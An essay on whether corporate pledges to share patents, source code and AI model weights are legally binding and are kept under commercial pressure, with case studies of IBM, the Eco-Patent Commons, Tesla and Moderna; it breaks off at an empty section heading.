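# Do corporate pledges to share technology openly survive commercial pressure?

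## What a sharing pledge is and how law can bind it

A sharing pledge is a firm's public promise to let others use its technology, either free or on easy terms that the firm states in advance. Carmakers and computer companies have made such promises about patents, software companies about source code, drug companies about gene data, and AI developers about the trained models behind their products. The practice took hold in the 1990s, when large computing firms began to back open-source software such as the Linux operating system, and it has since spread well beyond computing. Firms seldom take payment for these promises, but they expect other benefits, such as customers, allies, a market built around their own designs, a friendlier regulator, or good press.

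Later, a competitor may build a product on the shared technology and take sales from the company, or investors may ask why the company gives away its best asset. Whether the company then keeps its word depends partly on what it would lose by breaking it, and partly on whether anyone can enforce the pledge in court.

### Four kinds of promise

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. A patent pledge is the owner's promise not to enforce certain patents, or to license them on stated terms. In *Patent Pledges*, the law professor Jorge Contreras identifies three features: the owner acts voluntarily, makes the promise to the public or a large part of a market instead of to a contracting partner, and gets no direct compensation. Of the pledges Contreras had catalogued outside standards bodies by early 2015, most (128) were promises not to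 sue or to charge no royalty, while 20 were promises to license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms.

"Non-assertion covenant" is the legal term for a promise not to sue. The firm that makes the promise keeps its patents and usually sets limits, such as protecting only open-source software or only companies with fewer than twenty-five employees. *Playing Nice with Patents* (Maracke and Metzger, 2016) notes that most pledges also include a defensive termination clause, which ends the promise for anyone who sues the pledging firm for patent infringement.

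Software raises a different problem, because copyright covers code from the moment someone writes it. A developer who wants others to use, change and pass on a program publishes the source code under an open-source licence. A company may also commit to keeping later versions open. If it then relicenses the software, issuing new versions under a different licence, it breaks that commitment, though the old licence still covers the old code. Users can respond with a fork, a separately run project that continues from the last openly licensed version. Contreras distinguishes open-source licences from patent pledges made in favour of open-source software. A licence covers only the code that the firm released, whereas a patent pledge can protect code that the firm never wrote.

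A public-domain promise goes further in form, because the firm promises to give up exclusive rights altogether or never to acquire them, typically by publishing data it could have kept secret. Publication can also block other people's patents, since nobody can validly patent what is already public. Although a firm cannot take back a gene sequence it has published, it can stop publishing new ones.

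Promises to publish AI model weights are the newest kind of sharing pledge. Weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without going through the developer. "Open weights" means only that the developer has put the file up for download. The licence may allow nearly any use or forbid many. Developers often promise to release a model they have not finished, or to release their current model once its successor is out.

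### Permission granted, conduct promised

Many disputes over broken pledges depend on whether the firm granted a permission or only announced a plan. For example, a company might publish version 4 of a program under an open-source licence, and its chief executive might say in an interview that version 5 will be open too. Anyone who downloads version 4 has permission to use it under the licence, and if the company sues, it has to explain why the licence does not apply. If version 5 comes out closed, someone who only heard the interview would have to start the lawsuit, prove that the remark was a binding promise, and persuade a judge to make the company release version 5 or pay for withholding it.

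Patent pledges are hard to place on either side of this line. "We will not sue" is a statement about future conduct, but a patent is only a power to exclude, so a promise not to use it has the effect of a permission. American courts have tended to agree. Maracke and Metzger cite *De Forest Radio*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision holding that an owner grants a licence through any words or conduct from which another person may properly infer consent, if that person then acts on them. In 2009 a federal appeals court likewise treated a covenant not to sue as equivalent to a licence.

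The district court in Mannheim, Germany, reached the opposite conclusion in 2010. The case involved a settlement that gave one side an express licence and the other only a promise not to sue. The judges inferred that the parties had intended this difference. The promise therefore bound only the parties to the settlement, and a later buyer of the patent successfully enforced the patent. Both lines of cases concern deals between known parties, so neither settles what happens when a firm makes a promise to the public.

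A claim can fail because of the pledge's wording before any of this arises. Monsanto, the seed company, declared that it had never been its policy, and never would be, to sue farmers over trace amounts of its patented seed. Maracke and Metzger find it hard to predict whether an American judge would treat that as a promise or a description of policy. More recently, in *Patent pledges as portfolio management tools*, Contreras (2025) sorted pledges by legal structure into unilateral covenants, bilateral commitments and public licences, and asked when a beneficiary could enforce each type.

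### Six ways a promise can bind

A user who relies on a licence has the least to prove, only that the owner consented and that the use falls within the licence's terms. The user doesn't need to sue, because the licence is a defence if the owner does. A licence can also protect users after the owner no longer wants to honour it. In the United States, someone who buys a patent takes it subject to existing licences, and a licensee can elect to keep its rights if the owner goes bankrupt. It therefore matters a great deal to users whether a court will treat a pledge as a licence.

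To enforce a pledge as a contract, the claimant must show an offer, an acceptance, agreement between the parties and, in common-law countries, consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. The parties may sue, and sometimes so may a third party they meant to benefit. Maracke and Metzger sketch how a pledge might qualify: the firm offers not to enforce its patents on certain conditions, the user accepts by using the invention, and the user's compliance with the conditions is the consideration. The fewer conditions the firm sets, the less a court can count as consideration. In an interview with O’Connor (2013), Contreras objected that a statement posted on a website has none of the attributes of a contract, though contract law fits better in standards bodies whose members sign an agreement.

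A waiver is the giving up of a right by word or conduct. To rely on one, a user sued by the owner must show that the owner knew of the right and meant to give it up. But a waiver may last only until the owner withdraws it. A London court, for example, found that Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 patents was "at most a temporary forbearance", according to The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle*.

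Estoppel stops a firm from going back on a statement on which others reasonably relied. Promissory estoppel is the version most relevant to pledges, and American lawyers usually start from section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law. A person who relied on a promise may invoke estoppel by showing that the firm should reasonably have expected the promise to make someone act or hold back, that it did have this effect, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. The person need not have given or promised anything in return, which makes estoppel look well suited to pledges.

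A company that wants to enforce a pledge will find it hard to prove that it relied on the promise. Contreras cites a count of 251 technical standards in a single laptop, and the manufacturer is unlikely to have read every patent promise behind them. Maracke and Metzger add that the firm that made the promise can revoke it at any moment, and that a user's position is uncertain once the patent changes hands. Even if a claimant wins, the court may award less than the firm promised.

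A charitable trust binds property, so a claimant must show that an owner committed particular assets to trustees, or to a charity, for a public purpose. Those in charge must then use the assets for that purpose, and diverting them to private gain is a breach. A press release about sharing does not normally create such a trust. Ordinary members of the public usually cannot enforce one, even though it exists for their benefit. In the United States, enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, with a narrower role for trustees, directors and some donors.

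The last route is action by a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair methods of competition and against companies that deceive consumers. Contreras offers privacy as the model, because the FTC treats a company's public statements about how it handles personal data as binding and acts against companies that break them. A disappointed user may complain, but the agency decides whether to bring a case.

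Ordinary antitrust law, which private parties can also use, requires much more. The claimant must show coordination among competitors or conduct close to monopolisation, as well as harm to competition as a whole. As Contreras told O'Connor, that leaves out a firm without market power that breaks its pledge on its own.

Regulators have the most leverage when a firm wants something from them. In 2012, while the US Department of Justice was reviewing several large patent purchases, Apple, Google and Microsoft each assured the department that they would generally not seek court orders blocking products over certain patents essential to industry standards. No consent decree recorded these assurances, but the department relied on them when it approved the deals and, in Contreras's account, regarded them as binding.

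### The uncertain position in Germany

German law matters here because Germany is the most popular venue in Europe for patent suits, and a pledge more easily becomes a contract there. Maracke and Metzger explain that a German contract needs no consideration. The court asks what an objective reader would have understood the pledge to mean, and a user can accept it by using the invention, without telling anyone. The effect of such a contract is much less clear. A judge might treat the pledge as a licence, or might follow the Mannheim court and treat it as only a promise not to sue, which would not stop a later buyer of the patent from suing.

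Almost no pledge counts as a waiver, because a waiver requires the owner to send a signed declaration to the Patent Office. A looser doctrine, simple consent, comes from a copyright case. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice allowed Google's thumbnail copies of pictures, reasoning that people who put images online without blocking search engines had consented to them. Commentators criticized the decision harshly. If applied to patents, the doctrine would protect what users did before the firm changed its mind, even if the firm had labelled its pledge "not legally binding", but not what they did afterwards.

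A defendant could still plead good faith, on the principle that nobody may contradict their own earlier conduct to someone else's detriment. When Maracke and Metzger wrote, German courts had seldom applied this principle in patent cases, and never to a broken pledge. Choosing American law in the pledge would not remove the doubt, because questions such as the transfer of a patent follow the law of the country where the patent applies. Maracke and Metzger conclude that a user in Germany cannot be sure of a pledge's legal status.

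### Which pledges ought to bind

Contreras comes at the problem from the other end and sorts patent pledges by motive.

- Inducement pledges, the commonest, aim to get others to adopt a standard, a firm's own platform or a young technology. The owner reckons on earning more from their adoption than from shutting them out. Tesla's 2014 promise about its electric-car patents belongs here.
- Collective-action pledges pay off only if others make them too, as when companies swear off selling patents to businesses that exist to sue.
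- Voluntary-restraint pledges reassure someone with power over the firm, such as an agency reviewing a merger or a court hearing a case.
- Philanthropic pledges advance a public cause and polish the firm's image, sometimes with patents that matter little to its business.

His test for enforceability is whether the firm would reasonably expect its pledge to make others act or hold back. Inducement pledges pass this test, and collective-action pledges usually do. A voluntary-restraint pledge should bind when a regulator drops an investigation because of it. The case for binding is weaker when a firm makes the pledge during a lawsuit, because the judge can write it into an order. Philanthropic pledges should seldom bind. Companies often promise to respect the environment and support family values, but few people invest because of those promises.

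The test is sound, but motive is a poor guide to whether a pledge meets it. Contreras concedes that motives can be mixed, and that Tesla's pledge could be seen as an environmental gesture. He� also classes as philanthropic, and so seldom enforceable, a pledge by thirty-three companies not to be the first to use software patents against businesses with fewer than twenty-five people. But a start-up might well choose its product because of that pledge, and under section 90 what matters is what the companies should have expected, whatever their motives. The better reason for denying enforcement is that, as Maracke and Metzger note, the pledge's drafters said it was not legally binding.

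Contreras (2015), in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, proposes borrowing a presumption from securities law to close the gap over reliance. An investor who sues over a company's false statement need not have read it, because courts presume that the share price reflects public information. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988. Similarly, any market participant could enforce a patent pledge made to that market unless the pledging firm showed that the participant had knowingly rejected it. Later owners of the patent would also have to honour the pledge.

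The analogy is imperfect because share prices transmit news even to people who never read it, and product markets have nothing quite as efficient. Contreras answers that the presumption is fair only where pledges are common and well understood, so that a manufacturer may reasonably assume they exist. Mobile telephony might meet that condition, but an industry in which one firm has made one unusual promise would not.

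Notice therefore matters a great deal, and it is often poor. Firms make pledges in blog posts, interviews and testimony to Congress. They can later edit or delete these pledges, and may not mention them to whoever buys the patents. Contreras proposes a public registry, ideally at the patent offices, that would link each pledge to the patents it covers and keep a dated copy. He doubts that firms would register without encouragement, since they hardly use the existing American system for recording patent licences. Making registration compulsory would require a willing agency and a clear line between binding pledges and mere talk. As a compromise, he suggests a voluntary registry that would protect firms that register their pledges from antitrust claims based on deception. Firms could still change or retract a pledge, as long as the old text stayed on view. The registry would therefore settle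 disputes about what a firm had promised, but not about whether it could stop keeping the promise.

### Why openness loses its appeal

A company launching a new technology needs users more than revenue. Free access attracts users, who build compatible products, and each addition makes the technology more useful to the others. But everything they spend on equipment, training and design also makes it more expensive for them to leave. Once they are locked in, the owner can demand a royalty that reflects the cost of switching, which economists call hold-up. Some scholars doubt that hold-up is a serious risk in practice, but the investment that a pledge attracts still gives the owner an incentive to break it later.

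In a hypothetical example, a software company has promised to keep its program open, but closing it would bring in an extra $40 million over five years. The company weighs that gain against lost goodwill, a 40% chance of a fork that would cost it $30 million in sales, and the expected cost of a lawsuit, which is $2 million in fees plus the chance of losing $50 million in damages.

| Invented figures, $ million | Promise in a blog post (10% chance of losing in court) | Promise in a signed contract (60% chance of losing) |
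|---|---|---|
| Gain from closing | +40 | +40 |
| Lost goodwill | −9 | −9 |
| Expected loss to a fork | −12 | −12 |
| Expected legal cost | −7 | −32 |
| Net result of closing | +12 | −13 |

With these numbers, the company closes the program if it made the promise on a blog and keeps it open if it signed a contract. The decision switches to keeping it open when the chance of losing in court reaches 34%. Early in the program's life, when closing it might bring in only $5 million, the goodwill at stake would be enough to keep it open, and the legal form of the promise would hardly matter.

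The fork line applies only when users already have a copy of the openly licensed code, which they can keep developing. If a developer promised model weights but never published them, nobody can fork them, and removing that line doubles the gain from breaking the blog promise to $24 million.

### How a pledge can turn out

Six labels cover the outcomes.

- *Kept*: the firm did what it promised, for the people it promised and by the date it gave, if it gave one.
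- *Kept late*: the firm delivered in full, after that date.
- *Narrowed*: the firm still honours the pledge in part, but for fewer people, uses or products than it promised.
- *Revoked for the future*: the firm withdrew the pledge for later acts or later versions, and left alone what people did and the copies they took while it stood.
- *Revoked for past users*: the firm went after those earlier acts or copies as well.
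- *Lapsed*: the pledge stopped having any effect although nobody withdrew it. The programme closed, the web page vanished, or the release date passed and nothing followed.

A single pledge can have more than one label, but a promise that is not yet due has none. Revoking a pledge only for future use can still hurt existing users badly. For example, a manufacturer that built a factory relying on a patent pledge is protected for the goods it has already made, but needs a licence to make more.

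## Free patents from IBM, the Eco-Patent Commons and Tesla

Three of the best-known patent pledges came from IBM in 2005, from a group of industrial companies that IBM brought together in 2008, and from Tesla in 2014. All three are formally irrevocable, and none of the firms has withdrawn its pledge. Yet economists who studied the 2008 and 2014 pledges found no clear rise in the number of inventions that other firms built on the patents. When a small competitor tried to rely on IBM's 2005 pledge, the pledge covered only two of the more than 100 patents in the competitor's way.

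### IBM's 500 patents

On 11 January 2005 IBM (2005) promised open access to 500 of its software patents for people working on open-source software. The company had received more US patents than any other for twelve years running, and analysts put its licensing income at a billion dollars a year or more. IBM had a commercial reason to help Linux, an open-source operating system that competed with Microsoft's Windows and the systems of IBM's other rivals. Developers worried that IBM might one day use its patents against Linux.

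According to Cover Pages' *IBM Proposes a Patent Commons for Royalty-Free Open Source Software Development* (2005), the pledge was open to any individual, community or company working on or using open-source software. IBM counted software as open source if its licence let anyone read the source code and let recipients copy, change and distribute it without paying. Every licence then approved by the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, automatically met this definition. The pledge also covered foreign counterparts of the 500 patents. Gunderloy's *A new salvo in the software patent wars* (2005) noted that IBM described the pledge as legally binding and enforceable.

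*Recent IBM Patent releases* (Reedy, 2005) told developers of the Python programming language that IBM's commitment was irrevocable, with one exception. IBM could terminate it for any party that filed a lawsuit asserting patents or other intellectual property rights against open-source software, even if the suit did not target IBM. Larry Rosen, a lawyer who advised open-source projects, compared the arrangement to a nuclear umbrella, because a company that attacked any open-source program would expose itself to IBM's 500 patents.

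The gift of 500 patents was small by IBM's standards. ADTmag's *IBM seen challenging software industry with release of patents* (2005) put its value to the company at about $10 million, compared with $85 million for a database IBM had given away the year before. IBM held some 40,000 patents worldwide, so it had pledged about one in eighty. It had received 3,248 new US patents in 2004, and at that rate it would receive another 500 in about eight weeks.

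### The letter to TurboHercules

The pledge came under commercial pressure in 2009 over mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines use for work such as card payments and reservations. The machines brought in a small part of IBM's revenue, but according to the Associated Press' *IBM offers concession in EU antitrust case* (2011), IBM made a lot of money from the software and services that went with them.

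Hercules, an open-source emulator dating from 1999, threatened that business. It makes an ordinary server behave like an IBM mainframe, so customers can run their mainframe programs on much cheaper hardware. Its creator, Roger Bowler, founded a French company called TurboHercules in 2009 to sell products based on it. *Open Source Company Alleges IBM Antitrust; IBM Requests Analysis* (Saez, 2010) describes the correspondence that followed. In July 2009 Bowler asked IBM to license its mainframe operating system to customers who wanted to run it on TurboHercules machines, at a price IBM would set. IBM refused in November, writing that it could not reasonably be expected to license the system for "infringing platforms". Bowler replied that he was surprised, pointed to the 2005 pledge, and asked IBM to identify any intellectual property that Hercules infringed.

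Anzani (2010), the chief technology officer of IBM's mainframe business, replied on 11 March 2010 that IBM had "substantial concerns about infringement of patented IBM technology" and enclosed a list of patents "for illustration". He did not mention the pledge or threaten to sue, but he reminded Bowler that IBM had taken another company, PSI, to court over patents in the same field. In *IBM Breaks Open Source Patent Pledge*, Maynard, who managed the Hercules project, counted 106 patents and 67 applications on the list, said that two of the patents were among the 500 pledged, and accused IBM of breaking its word.

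TurboHercules had already filed a competition complaint with the European Commission on 23 March, accusing IBM of illegally tying its operating system to its own hardware.

IBM gave several answers to the accusation. Daniel Frye, who ran its open-systems development, assured the Linux Foundation that IBM would not sue any open-source software over any of the 500 patents. A spokesperson told reporters that the pledge was for "qualified open-source individuals or companies" and that IBM had serious doubts about TurboHercules, which was a member of organisations funded by Microsoft and other competitors. In a statement to Saez, IBM took a middle position, saying it would not assert the two patents if TurboHercules could establish that it was a qualified member of the open-source community. The trade association CCIA complained, correctly, that these statements conflicted.

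### Whether IBM broke its promise

IBM had promised not to "assert" the patents against the development, use or distribution of open-source software. Jones (2010), in *Why I Believe IBM is Free to Sue The Pants Off TurboHercules*, argued that Anzani's letter did not assert them. Bowler had asked for the list, a technology executive rather than a lawyer had signed the letter, and it did not demand that anyone stop. But Anzani gave infringement as a reason for refusing the licence, and the reference to PSI reads like a warning. Jones's argument is slightly stronger, because IBM neither sued TurboHercules nor ordered it to stop. IBM could also have refused to license its own operating system even if it had owned no patents.

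IBM's claim that TurboHercules might not "qualify" is much weaker. The pledge depended on the software's licence, and Hercules had a licence on the Open Source Initiative's list. IBM wrote nothing in 2005 about a company's motives or allies. Jones objected that TurboHercules was hardly an open-source company, since it sold Hewlett-Packard servers running Windows with its own optimised build of Hercules on top. That is a fair point about the servers and Windows, and about the optimised build if TurboHercules kept its source code private, but it doesn't remove the pledge's protection from Hercules itself.

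Jones also argued that TurboHercules lost any protection when it went to the Commission, because IBM had reserved the right to defend itself. But that reservation came from a different promise, made in August 2004, when an IBM executive told a Linux conference that the company would not use its patents against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, "unless of course we are forced to defend ourselves". The exception in the 2005 pledge applied only to lawsuits asserting intellectual property rights against open-source software. TurboHercules had instead filed a competition complaint against IBM, twelve days after the date on Anzani's letter.

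The limits that IBM and Jones pointed to therefore did not clearly apply, but IBM did not clearly break the promise either. If IBM had sued on the basis of its "qualified" test, it would have narrowed the pledge by adding a condition five years later. It never had to defend that reading in court. International Business Times' *Three firms drop EU antitrust complaints against IBM* reported that TurboHercules dropped its complaint in August 2011 for what it called business reasons. The Commission closed the tying case the following month. The right label for the pledge is "kept", although for some weeks IBM would not commit to it without conditions.

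Whether the pledge applied hardly mattered to TurboHercules, because a product that infringes 106 patents is still exposed to claims on 104 of them if the owner agrees not to enforce two. IBM made this point itself, telling Saez that there were "numerous other patents" for TurboHercules to consider. Software companies that needed only the 500 pledged patents may well have benefited, but a company that threatened IBM's mainframe business needed patents that IBM had never offered.

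### Ninety-four green inventions

In January 2008 IBM extended the idea to environmental technology by launching the Eco-Patent Commons with Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony. Large manufacturers hold many patents outside their main business, and IBM reasoned that some of these could do good elsewhere with almost no loss to their owners. *Pledging Patents for the Public Good* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2019) traces the scheme from launch to closure. Thirteen firms eventually pledged 248 patents covering 94 inventions. The patents outnumber the inventions because an owner needs a patent in each country where it wants protection. IBM, Bosch, Xerox and DuPont supplied 77 of the 94 inventions.

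Each member of the Eco-Patent Commons promised irrevocably not to assert its pledged patents against any machine, process or material that saved resources, reduced waste or pollution, or otherwise helped the environment. Under a defensive termination clause, an outsider lost this protection by asserting any patent against the pledging firm, whereas a fellow member lost it only by asserting an environmental one.

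Joining the Eco-Patent Commons was free and required pledging one patent. The organisers told firms they need not give up anything that was "an essential source of business advantage". Some members searched their portfolios carefully, and IBM used its own analytical tools to find patents it was not exploiting. Another company chose a patent because one of its senior environmental managers was a named inventor.

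Contreras and colleagues judged the quality of the pledged patents by comparing them with unpledged ones from the same technical class, patent office and year of first filing. They used the usual signs of value: how many countries the owner filed in, since owners tend to file in more when an invention matters to them; how many claims the patent had, since more claims usually protect more; and how often later patents cited it, since they cite important inventions more often.

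| Average per invention | Pledged | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Patents on the same invention (family size) | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Claims | 14.6 | 23.6 |
| Citations from later patents | 13.2 | 22.7 |
| Share granted | 73% | 51% |

The pledged patents look weaker on every measure except the share granted. However, Hall and Helmers had earlier found them less valuable than others in their technical class but about as valuable as the rest of the same firms' portfolios, so the firms had not simply pledged their worst patents.

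### Measuring the effect of the pledge

A free patent should attract more follow-on work than one that its owner might enforce. To test this, Contreras and colleagues examined how often patents filed up to 2016 cited 90 of the pledged inventions and 94 comparison inventions. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the gap between two groups before an event with the gap afterwards. This removes the effect of lasting differences in quality and of trends that affect both groups equally. If the pledge worked, citations to the pledged patents should have risen relative to the others after their owners pledged them.

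The pledged patents showed no clear gain in citations after the pledge. In a model that accounts for how citations rise and then fade as a patent ages, they drew about 25% fewer citations than the comparison group, and the gap stayed about the same after the pledge. The estimated change was one percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly sixteen points either way, so the data don't rule out a modest improvement. Simpler models gave weak evidence of a further fall.

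Citations are an imperfect measure of use, because a factory that adopts a pledged process and patents nothing generates no citations. The defensive termination clause might also discourage users from patenting their improvements, since they could not enforce those patents against the pledging firm without losing the pledge's protection. Contreras and colleagues therefore also wrote to inventors who had cited a pledged patent after the pledge. Only ten answered their questions. Five had known about the citation, and none had known that the patent was free to use. The sample is tiny, but all ten worked for Bosch, IBM, DuPont or Xerox, which were members of the scheme. If inventors at member companies did not know that these patents were free, probably few outsiders did.

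Even for people who found it, the website was hard to use. It listed the patents by company instead of by technology, usually showed only one patent for each invention, and contained some wrong numbers. Nobody offered the practical help needed to use a complicated process. Several company representatives believed that the main users would be in poorer countries, but the firms had taken out no patents in low-income countries and only twelve in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. The patents had therefore never stopped manufacturers in most of the developing world from using the inventions.

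### Why the commons closed

Companies could join the Eco-Patent Commons for free, so it had no money for staff, recruitment or help for users. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a Geneva association that IBM belonged to, ran it at first. The Environmental Law Institute in Washington took over in 2013, after IBM left the council. DuPont and Hitachi withdrew at about the same time. No firm had contributed a patent since 2011.

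Contreras interviewed representatives of seven member companies. All complained that they could not tell whether anyone was using the patents. The organisers had not asked users to register, for fear of putting them off. Without success stories, the representatives had little to show their superiors or the press. Several also said that their employers had lost interest in environmental programmes in general. The organisers closed the scheme in May 2016, and no member objected. At least three of the seven representatives learned that it had closed only when Contreras interviewed them, more than a year later.

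Under the scheme's rules, a pledge stays in force after the scheme closes or the patent's owner leaves it, so Hitachi is still bound by the pledge it made in 2011. The label is therefore again "kept" rather than "lapsed". By July 2017, however, only 17 of the 90 inventions the study followed still had an active patent or application. Thirty patents had reached the end of their term, and the owners had let another 29 lapse by not paying the renewal fees. This did users no harm, since anybody may use an invention once its patent has lapsed, but the unpaid fees suggest that the owners thought the patents were worth little.

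A pledge like this is poor evidence that firms resist commercial pressure. The members chose patents they did not need and promised not to enforce them, and no competitor gave them a commercial reason to break that promise.

### Tesla's "good faith"

Tesla offered much more than spare patents. In June 2014 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who "in good faith, wants to use our technology". Tesla (2014) presented this as a way to speed up the adoption of electric cars and compared enforcing its patents to laying landmines behind it.

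Musk did not define "good faith" in the announcement. *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), a student note in a law journal, still treated the phrase as undefined two years later. It concluded that the pledge was probably not an enforceable contract but should be one, and that courts should treat anything other than suing Tesla for infringement as good faith.

Tesla has since settled on a much stricter definition. On its legal page, which has a copyright notice running to 2025, the company promises irrevocably not to sue over activity relating to electric vehicles or related equipment as long as the other party acts in good faith. The promise covers patents that Tesla acquires later, with exceptions for jointly owned patents and for those that come with conflicting obligations. A party acts in good faith only if neither it nor any affiliated company has done any of the following:

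- asserted a patent or any other intellectual property right against Tesla, or asserted a patent against anybody else over electric-vehicle technology;
- challenged a Tesla patent;
- sold a "knock-off" that imitates the look of a Tesla product or suggests a link with Tesla, or given material help to someone who did.

Helping another company to bring such a claim or challenge, or having a financial stake in one, also counts.

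### What a user gives up

A carmaker that relies on one Tesla patent must in effect stop enforcing its own intellectual property rights against Tesla, including copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets unrelated to cars. It must also stop enforcing its electric-vehicle patents against the rest of the industry. Commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, warned that these conditions could have significant legal and business consequences. They most affect established manufacturers, which have thousands of patents, and hardly affect a start-up with none. IBM asked far less of users of its 500 patents, who could still sue anyone over anything except open-source software.

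The conditions are also hard to apply. As written, they give a company that has ever sued Tesla over intellectual property no obvious way to regain good-faith status. "Imitating" the appearance of a Tesla product could mean copying a dashboard or just following a design trend. According to *Electric vehicle patent pledges*, by the patent attorney firm Murgitroyd, the definition is so open that Tesla is left to interpret it.

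Losing good faith could be expensive because Tesla has kept its right to sue for past infringement. Suppose a carmaker builds 100,000 cars over five years with a cooling system that Tesla has patented, and then sues a rival for infringing its patent on a charging plug. Tesla could then sue the carmaker over the 100,000 cars it has already built, subject to any legal time limit, and over any it builds later. The more cars the carmaker sells, the more it risks by enforcing its own patents.

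Tesla calls the pledge "irrevocable and legally binding", but then rules out most of the ways a user might enforce it. It describes the pledge as a "standstill", a decision to hold back for the time being, and says that it has granted no licence, given no covenant not to sue and waived no claim, and that nobody acquires rights by estoppel. An American judge might look past these labels, since US courts have treated promises not to sue as licences, but a cautious company would not rely on that when planning a factory. Tesla is more generous than many pledging firms in promising to transfer its patents only to buyers who publicly commit to the same terms and require the same of later buyers. The wording is the same on Tesla's Australian site.

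### The lawsuit against Cap-XX

On 14 July 2023 Tesla sued Cap-XX, an Australian maker of supercapacitors, which store energy and release it faster than batteries can. In a Texas federal court, Tesla (2023) accused the company of selling products across the United States that infringed its patents. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Sues Cap-XX Over EV Battery Patents, Recalling Musk Pledge* (2023) suggested that the suit cast doubt on Musk's promise.

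The history of the dispute suggests that Tesla's suit was defensive. The two patents came from Maxwell Technologies, a capacitor maker that Tesla bought in May 2019, and Cap-XX sued Maxwell for infringement that September. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Tesla called its own suit a response. Techdirt's *Tesla, Who Famously ‘Freed’ Its Patents, Sues For Patent Infringement* opened with the suspicion that Tesla had broken its promise, but accepted that Tesla was responding to an earlier suit.

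The wording of the pledge gives Tesla a good but imperfect case. Cap-XX had sued Maxwell, and Tesla's definition of good faith mentions claims against "Tesla" without saying whether that includes its subsidiaries. If it does, Cap-XX was not acting in good faith. If it doesn't, Maxwell was a third party, and Cap-XX still fell outside the pledge if the dispute concerned electric-vehicle technology. Maxwell did make capacitors for electric vehicles. Cap-XX made supercapacitors for portable electronics, and the pledge never applied to the extent that Tesla was suing over those. To claim protection, Cap-XX would have needed "Tesla" to exclude subsidiaries and "electric vehicles" to be read in its favor.

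No court ruled on which of these readings is right. According to PatSnap's *Tesla v. CAP-XX*, the case ended in May 2024 with a dismissal that did not in itself prevent Tesla from suing again. The companies had reached a confidential settlement, and Alliance News reported that Cap-XX would make no payment to Tesla that Cap-XX considered material. The suit shows that the pledge leaves Tesla free to use its patents, including ones it has bought, against a company that sues one of its businesses first, but it doesn't show that Tesla broke its promise.

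### Other firms' response to Tesla's offer

Wang (2025), in *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation*, studied the effect of Tesla's pledge using patent and company data from 2009 to 2019. The analysis used difference-in-differences, as Contreras and colleagues had, and a variant that builds a weighted comparison group. Other firms did not produce meaningfully more new inventions based on Tesla's technology after 2014. But firms that cited Tesla's patents moved closer to its designs, so the pledge may have influenced the kind of work they did even though it did not increase the amount.

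Wang suggests that the vagueness of "good faith" and its legal risk may have kept other firms away. This is plausible, but Wang did not test it directly. Established carmakers may have had adequate technology of their own, or may have used Tesla's without patenting anything, in which case the study would have missed them. Still, the explanation that fits the Eco-Patent Commons does not easily fit Tesla. The Commons' members had offered patents that attracted little interest even before they were free, whereas Tesla offered its whole portfolio while it led the market for electric cars, on conditions that a large competitor would find hard to accept.

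Tesla's patenting rose by more than 130% after the pledge, but Wang found no matching change in the amount or quality of its innovation. Wang reads this as an effort to widen the reach of Tesla's intellectual property. Because the pledge covers future patents, each new patent expands what Tesla offers. It also gives Tesla another patent to enforce against any user that sues it, which makes the pledge easier for Tesla to keep.

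## Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 patents

In October 2020 Moderna, an American biotechnology company, promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. Unlike IBM and Tesla, it did not call its pledge irrevocable. In March 2022 it withdrew the promise for wealthier countries, and within another six months it was suing Pfizer and BioNTech, which make a competing vaccine. Courts in London and Düsseldorf have since held that the two companies had Moderna's permission to use its technology only until it withdrew the promise.

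### From the pledge to the lawsuits

Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. They deliver it to the body's cells, which then make a viral protein that the immune system learns to recognise. Moderna had worked on mRNA medicines since 2010, but in October 2020 it still had no products on the market.

On 8 October 2020 Moderna said in a public statement that other COVID-19 vaccines in development might use its patented technology. It promised that, until the pandemic ended, it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the disease. It also offered to license the patents for use after the pandemic. The statement ended with a long paragraph warning about "forward-looking statements".

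Pfizer and BioNTech were well advanced with their vaccine by then. According to the High Court's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), they began working together on an mRNA vaccine in January 2020. In July they agreed to supply the British government with 30 million doses if regulators approved the vaccine, and they planned to make up to 1.3 billion doses by the end of 2021.

By July 2021 Britain had more vaccine than it could use, and clinics were discarding doses. On 7 March 2022 Moderna published what it called an update, saying it would never enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies that made vaccines solely for the 92 low- and middle-income countries covered by the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX. Moderna wrote that supply was no longer a barrier in other countries, and that it expected companies supplying them to respect its intellectual property, which it would license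 on commercially reasonable terms. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told the *Wall Street Journal* that with plenty of vaccine available he did not understand why "we should not get rewarded for the things we invented".

Under the update, Pfizer needed a licence to make doses for France, but not for any of the 92 poorer countries. Moderna therefore narrowed the pledge overall. It made the pledge permanent for the poorer countries but revoked it for companies' future supply to the rest of the world.

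Moderna began suing in August 2022, first in the United States and Germany. In England, Pfizer and BioNTech asked the court on 23 September to revoke two Moderna patents, and Moderna sued them for infringement three days later. *Moderna and Freshfields triumph in Düsseldorf against BioNTech and Pfizer* (Klos, 2025) reported that Moderna sought damages only for sales after the update and did not ask any court to take the rival vaccine off the market. *A return to normalcy* (Noonan, 2026) found the same restraint in the other patent disputes over COVID-19 vaccines.

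### Whether Moderna had given permission

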